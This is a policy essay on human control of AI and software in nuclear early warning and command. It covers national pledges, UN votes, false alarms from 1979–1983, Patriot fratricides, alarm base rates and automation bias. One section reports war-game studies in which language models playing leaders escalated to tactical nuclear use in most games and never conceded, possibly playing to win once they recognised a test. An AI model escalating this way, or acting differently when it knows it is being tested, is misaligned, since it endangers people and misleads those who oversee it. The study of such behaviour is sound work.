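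Few people will report their own mistakes if doing so could end their career. American aviation has addressed this since 1976 through a confidential reporting scheme run by NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A military version could share reports between units while keeping them classified, but crews would need convincing that their reports would not go straight to the commander who writes their appraisals.

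Shared reports would also give each centre more data. If 20 centres ran the same model with the same settings and monitored it equally well, each could count the clean actions of all 20, and one week of shared reports would provide as much data as 20 weeks at one site. If models were replaced monthly, no centre could collect that much alone before its model changed. The programme is part of the defence bill, which will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January.

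## What states have promised about nuclear decisions

An American commander can test the assistant in her own warning centre, but for the software in a Russian or Chinese one she depends on what those governments say. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now declared that people will stay in control of their nuclear weapons or of decisions to use them. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects these statements and lists none from Israel or North Korea.

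The idea of such a pledge is recent. In 2021 a US commission on AI and national security recommended that states affirm that only human beings can authorise nuclear use. Chris McGuire, who worked at the White House that year, told ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials found the proposal weird when he raised it. He thinks the proposal got into the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the main statement of American nuclear policy, partly because the officials had more important things to argue about.

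### Deciding, executing and informing

A pledge of human control can cover up to three stages of nuclear use. Informing includes the warning and advice the leader acts on. Deciding is the leader's choice whether to use a weapon. Executing is everything that carries out that choice, from sending the order to firing the missile. A government that promises human control only over the decision remains free to automate the other two stages.

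| Statement | Key words | Deciding | Executing | Informing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Yes | Unclear | No |
| US, Britain and France, July 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes | Yes | Yes, where critical |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes | No | No |
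| US Congress, section 1638, December 2024 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Assumed | Yes | No |
| Pakistan, reply to a UN resolution of 2024 | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Yes | No | No |
| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Implied | Partly | No |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Yes | Unclear | No |
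| US report to the treaty conference, May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russian report to the same conference, 2026 | "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

A warning program could score a radar track as a probable attack and show a leader the score before any officer has looked at it. The Biden–Xi wording allows this, because the leader still decides. But it would break the promise that France, the United Kingdom and the United States made in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) if the score counts as "critical".

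Each government decides for itself what is critical. The most natural reading of the promise is that a person has to assess what the software produces before it reaches the leader. The three governments cannot have meant that a person must do all the processing, because software has filtered warning data for decades without anyone approving each step. The paper never mentions AI, so the promise applies equally to a simple program from the 1970s. The paper also includes another promise, missing from the Arms Control Association's list, to give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis.

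Biden and Xi's statement covered much less. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House under Biden, called it simpler and less expansive. He described it as the same sentence in both governments' accounts of a meeting, rather than an agreement.

Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defence act is American law, but it only states a policy and creates no offence. Congress declared that AI "should not compromise" the working of nuclear weapons, the checking of orders, or the rule that humans carry out a president's nuclear order. The section does not address how a president comes to believe that an attack is under way.

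The Trump administration's report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) went further than the statute by keeping the word "informing", but it shortened the wording of the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The review promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision, while the new report promises one "for informing and executing" it. The change may have been meant only to shorten the sentence. Read literally, though, the new wording would require only one person somewhere in the warning process, whereas the older text required human involvement at every critical step.

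Britain's statement of June 2022 applies "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", so the government was openly leaving room for such use. China's white paper concerns weapons and the prevention of "unauthorized actions", which is the "never" half of the always/never rule. A warning satellite is not a weapon, and nothing in the Chinese sentence extends to it. Russia's covers the whole "field of nuclear weapons", which may include warning, but a person can play the decisive role while software does nearly all of the work. (The Russian wording is an unofficial machine translation.)

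Pakistan supports the principle and urges "all nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it, a term that in the NPT means only the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Like the three Western powers, Pakistan also endorsed the Blueprint for Action, the outcome of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. The Blueprint repeats those powers' 2022 wording, including the word "informing", so on paper Pakistan has accepted a wider principle than China or India has.

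None of these statements is a treaty, and diplomacy in 2026 did not produce one. The NPT review conference ended without an agreed document, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). In November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that the three countries were seeking an agreement on human control of nuclear decisions. The leaders' joint declaration promised talks on nuclear risks, according to Ozimek's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* adds that they set no timeline. Neither of these last two accounts mentions any commitment on AI.

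### A resolution that no nuclear power supported

In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution proposed by Mexico, the UN General Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. This is wider than any national pledge because it covers whole systems, not just critical actions. The Assembly also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell other states, voluntarily, how they carry out those policies. The resolution does not bind member states.

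The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Klare (2025) in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan abstained.

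France, Britain and the United States promised human control in 2022 but voted against a resolution demanding it. In their joint *Explanation of vote* (2025), they repeated their promise almost word for word and objected that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The objection is partly fair, because the resolution praises AI as a possible aid to verifying disarmament but contains nothing about improving early warning. Switzerland voted in favour but also thought the drafters could have explained how AI might help prevent nuclear war.

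India abstained. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said that humans would take decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that states did not yet share an understanding of the concepts involved. India also thought AI might improve nuclear command and did not want to stigmatise a whole technology. Japan also abstained because it wanted more balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt voted yes but regretted how much Mexico had conceded to seek support from nuclear-armed states, which it did not get.

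States without nuclear weapons have kept pressing for human control. On 4 December 2026, the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of all such weapons and specifically mentioned AI in early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

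### What would count as control

India's point about shared concepts raises a real difficulty. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) observe that one country may equate human control with a human in the loop and another with a human on the loop. Countries also define the system to be controlled differently. China uses "nuclear command, control and communications" mainly for software and applications, while the American term also covers the infrastructure for warning, planning and directing forces.

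The phrase with the most philosophical work behind it is "meaningful human control". Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and how it may affect the world, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

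Suppose an officer tells the program that scores radar tracks that the radar is overdue for calibration. If the score drops, the program is tracking a fact that matters to the crew. If the score stays at 95% whatever the officer enters, tracking has failed, even with an officer in the loop. Tracing fails if the engineers who know how the program goes wrong have left and the crew never learned. On this definition, having a person press the button is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control.

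The American standard for weapons, set out in Directive 3000.09, is "appropriate levels of human judgment". The United States told UN weapons talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the weapon, the setting and the function. It also distinguished judgement from manual control, so a commander who decides when, where and why to release a missile has exercised judgement even if nobody can steer the missile afterwards. The standard suits a missile with a short flight and a known target, but it is much less clear when anyone exercises judgement over a warning program that runs all year.

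In a December 2024 comment to the UN, Russia accepted human control of AI weapons as an "important constraint" and said the human decision-maker bears responsibility for the use of force. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

Russia is right about the law, although its own formula, a "decisive role" for people, has no settled legal meaning either. Its objection is also weaker than it seems, because treaties often start with undefined terms. Additional Protocol I requires "feasible" precautions and forbids "excessive" civilian harm, and both terms gained their meaning through military practice and court cases. Nuclear command offers few chances for that, because the practice is secret and no court will ever hear a series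 of nuclear cases, so states would have to agree on the meaning beforehand. They are not close to doing so even for conventional weapons. *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (Africanews, 2026) reports that UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a promise of up to two more years of discussion, and that Russia, the United States and Israel were among those opposing regulation.

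### Is a human in the loop enough?

A pledge limited to the launch decision makes sense if one accepts the following argument.

1. A person makes the final decision to use nuclear weapons.
2. That person can always refuse.
3. So AI used earlier in the process, in warning or advice, adds no new danger of nuclear war.

The first two steps are valuable because they rule out a machine that starts a war by itself. A leader may also disbelieve a warning for reasons that don't come from sensors, such as the lack of any dispute that would explain an attack. The third step is the problem, because a leader who can refuse still needs a reason to refuse, and the software may have removed that reason.

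Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, offer a way to see this. They borrow a method from nuclear power plants, where engineers draw an "event tree" of everything that has to go wrong before an accident and multiply the probabilities. Here is a tree for a false attack track, with invented numbers:

- The warning software produces a convincing false track once in 20 years.
- Backup systems fail to correct it one time in 100.
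- The duty crew fails to catch it one time in 100.
- A leader who receives the warning orders a launch one time in 100.

Multiplying these together gives one accidental launch in 20 million years. Suppose new software merges the sensor readings, so that the crew sees only a finished track and misses half of the false ones. The risk rises to one in 400,000 years. If the leader also finds the cleaner picture more persuasive and launches one time in ten, the risk rises to one in 40,000 years. That is a 500-fold increase, even though a human has full power to refuse in every version of the tree.

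Unlike filtered information, false confidence can mislead a leader who sees everything. If a real surprise attack has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year, and the software always detects one but also gives a false warning once a century, a false warning is about ten times as likely as a real one. Even with such an excellent system, an alarm would mean only a 9% chance that missiles are coming. A leader who has heard that the system is "99% reliable" may take that as the chance of an attack. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) makes the related point that good average accuracy does not show whether a particular output is one of the rare mistakes, and for that reason proposes extending meaningful human control to decision support. It also raises the unsettled legal question of whether a state is excused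 if it strikes back in the honest but mistaken belief that it is under attack.

Saltini and Pan want governments to replace the simple pledge with a numerical limit, for example an accidental launch risk below one in 10 million per year. The first version of the tree would meet that limit and the other two would not. An advantage of their proposal is that it applies to any technology, including older technology. But by the rule of three, demonstrating such a rate from experience would take 30 million accident-free years, so analysts would have to build the figure from estimates for each branch. Nobody has a sound estimate of how a president would respond to a false warning. Saltini and Pan concede that the method handles human factors poorly and that governments might find the risk impossible to quantify. The method is still useful for comparing two designs, because the leader's branch may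 be equally uncertain in both.

### Could better warning give leaders more time?

The strongest argument for using AI in early warning is that it would give a leader more time to think. McGuire, who helped bring about the American pledge, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong and expects AI to be hugely beneficial in detection. Vaddi adds that even a few extra minutes would matter a lot to a president deciding whether to attack, wait or do something else.

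Amoroso and colleagues call this an illusion. Because one false positive could be catastrophic, someone has to check the program's output, and checking may use up the time the program saved. Checking takes longer if nobody can tell how the program reached its answer.

The invented 30-minute timetable from the first section, which left the President ten minutes, helps weigh the two views. Software cannot shorten the ten minutes of radar confirmation, because the crew is waiting for the missile to come into the radar's view. It might cut assessment from five minutes to two, giving the President 13. If the crew then needs two minutes of extra checking, he has 11. If it needs four, he has nine, one minute fewer than without the software.

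Amoroso and colleagues are right that a faster program does not guarantee more time to decide. They overstate the point if they mean that it cannot help. Crews already check the current software's output, so only the extra checking a new program requires would reduce the time it saves. Experiments with real crews could settle whether a given program leaves them more time to decide.

The timetable also shows that the biggest time saving would come from trusting the satellite software enough not to wait for the radar. This would give the President up to ten more minutes but take away his independent confirmation. Leaders can gain far more time without any AI by planning to absorb an attack before responding. If a government does install faster software, it has to reserve the saved minutes for the leader, or planners may use them to launch sooner. The 2022 promise of "sufficient time" is the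 only pledge in the table that includes anything like this.

### Language models in simulated crises

"Informing" a leader's decision covers both warning and advice, and language models could come to supply some of the advice. Su and colleagues point out that there have been too few nuclear crises to train a specialised system, which pushes developers towards general language models.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three such models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. On each turn, a model announced what it would do, then chose what it actually did from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Full strategic attacks were rare. No model chose to give way, even when it was losing. Pravda.Ru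 describes the same 95% as "nuclear blackmail or escalation", which doesn't distinguish between threatening to use a nuclear weapon and using one.

Twenty-one games is a small sample. Even if the games were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 76% to nearly 100%, and they were not independent, because the same three models played all of them. The lack of human players in the same scenarios is a bigger problem, because people also escalate in war games, where nobody dies, and a menu full of nuclear options encourages players to use them. The models may have recognised that they were in a game and played to win.

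*Human vs. Machine* (2024), an earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues, put national security experts and language models through the same fictional clash between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly in particular actions, and their behaviour changed with their instructions. ChinaTalk's introduction overgeneralises when it describes AI systems in such games as "more trigger-happy than humans", though that may be true of some models under some instructions.

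A limit that matters more here is that the models in all these studies played leaders, while militaries are likely to use them as advisers. A better experiment would give a model's advice to half of a group of officers and compare their choices with those of the other half, who received none. Until someone does that with current models, the simulations give reason to distrust a language model's list of options in a nuclear crisis, but they can't show how far an officer would follow it. The concern is strongest where a tired staff lets the model draw up the list, because a president could refuse every option on it without learning that the model had left out a ceasefire.

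### Perimeter

The hardest case for any pledge is Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership's death, which entered service in 1985. Public knowledge of it rests largely on interviews with former Soviet officers and designers, many of them collected in David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009). In outline, it worked like this:

1. In a crisis, the leadership activated the system and so gave permission in advance.
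2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as light, shock waves and radiation.
3. The system checked whether communications with the military leadership still worked.
4. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, authority passed to a small crew in a deep bunker.
5. The crew could launch special rockets that flew over the country and broadcast the firing order to the missiles below.

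According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter with no crew, but rejected it. A Russian general confirmed in 2011 that the system still existed, but its current design, including any use of AI, is secret.

Perimeter satisfies a pledge that humans will make the launch decision, because officers make it. But these officers are underground and cut off, and almost everything they know comes from the system. Like the human in the loop in the argument above, they have full power to refuse but hardly any independent information on which to base a refusal. Russia's 2026 promise of "strict oversight" by its highest leaders cannot help at that point either, because the system exists for the case in which those leaders are dead and their only oversight was switching it on.

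In the rejected version, which had no crew, a leader could activate the system and it could fire two days later after detecting explosions. It is harder still to say whether a human being would have controlled that decision to use nuclear weapons. A defender could argue that the leader made a conditional decision, just as Eisenhower did when he pre-delegated authority to his commanders. The Biden–Xi wording does not exclude that argument, but the 2022 wording does, because nobody would be involved in executing the decision. McGuire reads the principle more narrowly, as covering only the first use of nuclear weapons, and says that once they are flying "all bets are off". On that reading, Perimeter falls outside the principle altogether.

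The same question arises when the leader is still alive. Vaddi imagines a president approving one general option, after which autonomous systems already in the region find and hit the targets themselves. Software would make hundreds of choices after the president's decision. Vaddi stresses that no American nuclear weapon works that way now. No pledge specifies how long before an attack the human decision may be made, or how much it may leave undecided.

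Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, made a serious argument that it reduced the pressure to launch quickly. A leader who expects to lose the power to retaliate has to act on the first credible warning, but with Perimeter running he can wait, because retaliation no longer depends on his survival. If Yarynich was right, automation gave Soviet leaders more time than any improvement in warning could have. It also created a risk that the sensors and the bunker crew would one day misread a disaster as an attack. Perimeter may have calmed Soviet leaders, but the Soviet Union kept it secret, so it could not deter an enemy who did not know it existed.

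### What another state could check

Saltini and Pan note that there is no simple way to verify these pledges. Arms control has traditionally relied on counting large objects. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and under New START, the American–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could visit bases and count the warheads on a missile. Human control can't be counted this way because it depends on wiring, software and the habits of a duty crew, all of which can change overnight.

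The nearest precedent is a discouraging one, the 1994 agreement between the United States and Russia to stop aiming their missiles at each other. It concerned a setting in the missiles' computers that crews could reverse within minutes and the other side could not check. The agreement did no harm, but it gave neither side a reason to plan differently. The three Western powers made a similar promise in their 2022 paper.

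Pravda.Ru lists technical proposals that include one-way links between intelligence software and command centres, and mechanical locks that need two keys. An inspector could look at a lock and confirm that it needs two people. But a lock covers only execution, where governments already have the strongest reasons to keep people in charge. To check "informing", the inspector would have to see how warning data reaches the crew and the leader. No nuclear state is likely to allow this, because the same knowledge would help an enemy to blind the system or cut the leader off. A cryptographic fingerprint of the warning software could show, without revealing the code, that nobody had changed it since the last visit. But it would not show what the software does, or whether the system was actually running it.

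The promise that people will decide on launch is therefore easier to trust than the promise about how that decision is informed. The first is believable without inspection, since few leaders want to hand the launch decision to anyone, human or machine. The second is less secure because every nuclear state has a motive to speed up its warning and would lose little by interpreting "critical" loosely.

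Governments could make that second kind of promise more exact without opening their command centers to inspection. One could declare, for instance, that no attack warning goes to its leader until two officers have each seen separate readings from two kinds of sensor. Rivals could not confirm this directly, but a specific rule has to appear in manuals, training and exercises, so foreign intelligence services and the country's own officers would have some chance of noticing if the declaration were false. A promise that people will have "a decisive role" is too vague to check this way. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice.

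## When a human decision is a real check

A manual can require two officers and two kinds of sensor, and the officers can still approve whatever appears on the screen. Their decision is a real check only if they would probably have decided differently had the machine been wrong. For that, four conditions have to hold:

- **Independent information.** The person can see evidence that has not passed through the machine whose output they are judging.
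- **Enough time.** The person can look at that evidence and think about it before the action takes effect.
- **Authority to refuse.** A refusal stops the action, or at least holds it until someone else has looked.
- **Willingness to refuse.** The person believes the machine can be wrong, and does not expect to suffer for saying so.

A human decision is a real check only if the person has time, information to test the software's output against, the authority to overrule it, and a willingness to doubt it. An officer with an hour to spare, a working radar and full authority is no safeguard if she thinks the software never makes mistakes. The pledges on nuclear weapons deal mostly with authority, which is the easiest of the four conditions to write down.

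A reviewer can be useful without redoing an AI's work, because refuting a claim often takes much less work than producing it. It takes a computer to turn thousands of sensor readings into an attack track, but one look at a radar that shows an empty sky can be enough to discredit the track. American officers did much the same in 1979 and 1980. This weakens the argument, made in an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that a reviewer must either redo the AI's work, which leaves little point in having the AI, or serve little purpose himself.

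### November 1979: a test on the live screen

On 9 November 1979 the main warning display at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident in a memo to President Carter, which Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded through his superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. A simulated attack from test software had entered the live display. The system then automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed.

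NORAD's staff could not tell at once from the display that the attack was false. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's command centre received some readings directly from the sensors. Within a minute, officials at both had noticed that these readings did not match the display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The radars were working normally and had detected no missiles, and the satellites had detected no launches.

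A senior officer at the Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference, one level below the call that brings in the President. In Brown's account, the participants judged the attack false in under six minutes. An Air Force history page, *November 9, 1979*, gives the time as eight minutes.

Those minutes were enough in 1979, but some warnings leave fewer. Colonel William Odom, who forwarded Brown's memo, took a call about a missile supposedly launched from a submarine off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* quotes him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The call was probably about the false alarm of 3 October 1979, when a radar in Oregon registered a falling rocket body as a launch.

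All four conditions held on 9 November for the decision that mattered most, but they did not prevent smaller reactions. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, ten fighters took off, and the President's airborne command post took off without him.

The cause is still uncertain. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the usual story that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls that a distortion, because the test software moved into the live display "inexplicably" and engineers could not reproduce the failure. Brown nevertheless told President Carter that a new rule on connecting test computers had made a repeat impossible. He may have been right about that fault, but a different one caused the next alarms.

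### June 1980: random twos

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a dummy attack message to confirm that the lines were working. The message had zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980, a faulty chip in the machine that prepared these messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

The most serious alarm came on 3 June. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs it from declassified papers in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). The papers disagree on some details, but the sequence on the American east coast was roughly this:

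- **02:25.** SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200.
- **02:27.** SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything.
- **02:31.** SAC's screen has cleared, but now shows 2,020 land-based missiles.
- **02:37.** The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles.
- **02:39.** The Pentagon's duty officer opens a missile display conference, the lowest level of call. Soon afterwards a screen shows 220 missiles that have already landed.
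- **02:40.** NORAD judges the information false.
- **02:49.** The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference.
- **02:51.** Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off.
- **02:57.** The conference ends, and SAC stands down a minute later.

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated and reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were false. The officers could tell because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), NORAD's own screen never showed the false data because it received its information by another route. But NORAD had no display of what it was sending to everyone else,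 so although it could tell SAC that there was no attack, it could not explain why SAC was seeing one.

Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly", since people had caught the machine's error before anyone took irrevocable action. Podvig concludes instead that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". Officers with direct access to the sensors still gave weight to a screen of random numbers and, following their checklists, escalated the alert nine minutes after NORAD had called it false. Hart and Goldwater explain the threat assessment conference as a way of ending the incident and making sure everybody knew there was no threat, an explanation Podvig finds far too generous.

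The events of 6 June support him. NORAD was running the same equipment, hoping to reproduce the fault, and it did. SAC's screen filled with missiles and the crews started their engines again, although everyone knew by then that the system produced false warnings. The missile display conference ended after four minutes, but SAC took another 13 to end its alert.

In SAC's defense, starting an engine is easy to reverse, while a bomber that waits for certainty may be destroyed on the runway. The duty officer had also been told to alert the crews on any indication of attack, so his role in that decision was to pass on the alarm. After June, SAC made him a check on the alarm by telling him that, under most conditions, he should first compare NORAD's data with what came directly from the sensors.

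Podvig asks readers to imagine that the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI instead of random numbers. A call to NORAD might settle nothing if nobody there knew how the AI had reached its conclusion. Two of the officers' three reasons for doubt were the senseless numbers and the disagreement between screens. Software that combines conflicting inputs into one plausible picture and sends it to every command post would remove both of these signs of a false alarm.

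### Petrov in 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites reported an American missile launch and then several more, five in most accounts. The officer on duty was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* reports him saying that radar operators had registered no missiles, but that they were only a support service and the protocol put the computer's readings first. He was suspicious because the alert was so strong and clear. Five missiles was also an absurdly small number to start a nuclear war with.

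He reported a false alarm, though by his own account he was "only 50/50" (The Times of Israel, *I realized that I had to make some kind of decision*). The satellite system had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket plumes.

Petrov had less authority than popular versions of the story suggest. He could not launch anything, and he could not stop the alarm from going up the chain of command, because the computer sent it automatically. At least three more layers of command had to assess it. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, has said that the leadership would have waited for the radars to confirm an attack before retaliating. Petrov's report was therefore one check in a series, and the later checks would also have had to fail for the false alarm to lead to a retaliatory launch.

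His willingness to refuse is still remarkable. The satellite system's designers took particular pride in having a computer make the assessment, and under the protocol he was supposed to rely on it. He got no reward, most likely because rewarding him would have exposed the satellites' failure. Armed forces that want officers to doubt a machine have to reward them for being right, even when that embarrasses the people who bought it.

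### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its software classifies what the radar detects, and the system can fire automatically or on a crew member's command. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's accident report (2004), the software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading for the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had lost power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not consult its battalion headquarters. The crew had about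 a minute to decide, and it fired.

Investigators found that the criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile were too broad. They also found that the crew's training had focused on recognising threats in general and neglected false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April another battery's screen showed a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", and because the system was in automatic mode, that order made it fire. The crew had authority to refuse, but nobody knew they were deciding to shoot.

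The crew in Kuwait also had authority, but its only independent source of information, a reply signal, had failed. It had a minute to decide, and its training gave it little reason to doubt the software. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had been taught to trust it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who spent years studying Patriot crews, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are very poor at watching an automated system and stepping in at the right moment.

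The Board also noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even a very small rate of misclassifying aircraft as missiles would produce more false missiles than real ones.

### The arithmetic of alarms

The same problem is far worse in nuclear warning, where real attacks are much rarer. Suppose the chance that an attack is under way in any given hour is one in a million. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of quiet hours, or about nine times a year. (All these figures are invented.)

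In a billion such hours, an attack would be under way in 1,000, and the sensor would sound the alarm in 990 of those. It would also sound a false alarm in about a million of the quiet hours. Only 990 of the roughly 1,001,000 alarms would be genuine, so the chance of an attack given a single alarm is about 0.1%.

A second sensor that is just as good and fails for unrelated reasons would confirm 980 of the 990 genuine alarms but only 1,000 of the million false ones. When both sensors sound the alarm, the chance of attack is therefore 980 in 1,980, or about 50%.

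If one AI processes both feeds, their errors may become correlated. Suppose that when the AI falsely detects missiles in the satellite data, it also detects them in the radar data one time in ten. The number of false double alarms then rises from 1,000 to 100,000. The crew still sees two sensors in agreement, but the chance of attack when they agree has fallen to about 1%.

The table repeats the calculation for a crisis in which the chance of attack is one in 1,000 before any alarm sounds.

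| What has sounded | Chance of attack in quiet times | Chance of attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two sensors with unrelated errors | 50% | 99.9% |
| Two sensors, sharing 1% of false alarms | 9% | 99% |
| Two sensors, sharing 10% of false alarms | 1% | 91% |
| Two sensors, sharing half of false alarms | 0.2% | 66% |

Even a 1% overlap removes most of what the second sensor adds in quiet times. Testing the two feeds separately would not reveal the overlap, because each would still have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

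In a crisis, one alarm is as convincing as two independent ones in quiet times. That is correct if the chance of attack really has risen a thousandfold, but no sensor measures that chance. Leaders estimate it from intelligence reports, which an AI may have summarised. If the summaries overstate an enemy's preparations and the warning software then raises a false alarm, the two errors reinforce each other. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who thinks that if relations with Moscow had been worse during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers might have been jumpier and might have launched bombers.

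When an attack is very likely, leaders still have to decide what to do about it. Those who plan to absorb a strike before responding can wait even if the probability of attack is 99.9%.

Agreement between two kinds of sensor can establish that somebody has launched a missile, but not whether the launch is a genuine threat, and better software cannot remove that limit. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training, and one appeared to be on a course that could reach the United States, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). The missiles were real, so every working sensor would have correctly detected them. Agahi points out that judging the threat takes political and military context that an AI may lack.

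Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine missile display conferences from January 1979 to June 1980, and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Four led to threat assessment conferences, and none involved an actual attack. An officer who called every one of the 147 harmless would have been right every time. The record is therefore good evidence that crews did not overreact disastrously, but it is no evidence that they would have recognised a real attack. Brown worried about this in June 1980, when he told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a true one.

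### What experiments have found

These incidents suggest that people sometimes defer to a machine even when they have better evidence. Psychologists have tested this automation bias for decades, mostly on civilians.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had students fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to flag an event that needed a response, students with the aid caught it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without one. When the aid wrongly prompted them to act, about two-thirds did so, even though other instruments contradicted it and the experimenters had told them those instruments were completely reliable.

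The largest study of the question in a security setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, saw advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Short familiarisation courses may therefore move people from distrust to overconfidence. But the experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge rather than training anyone, so it cannot show that a course would have this effect. The participants were also members of the public, and no lives were at stake.

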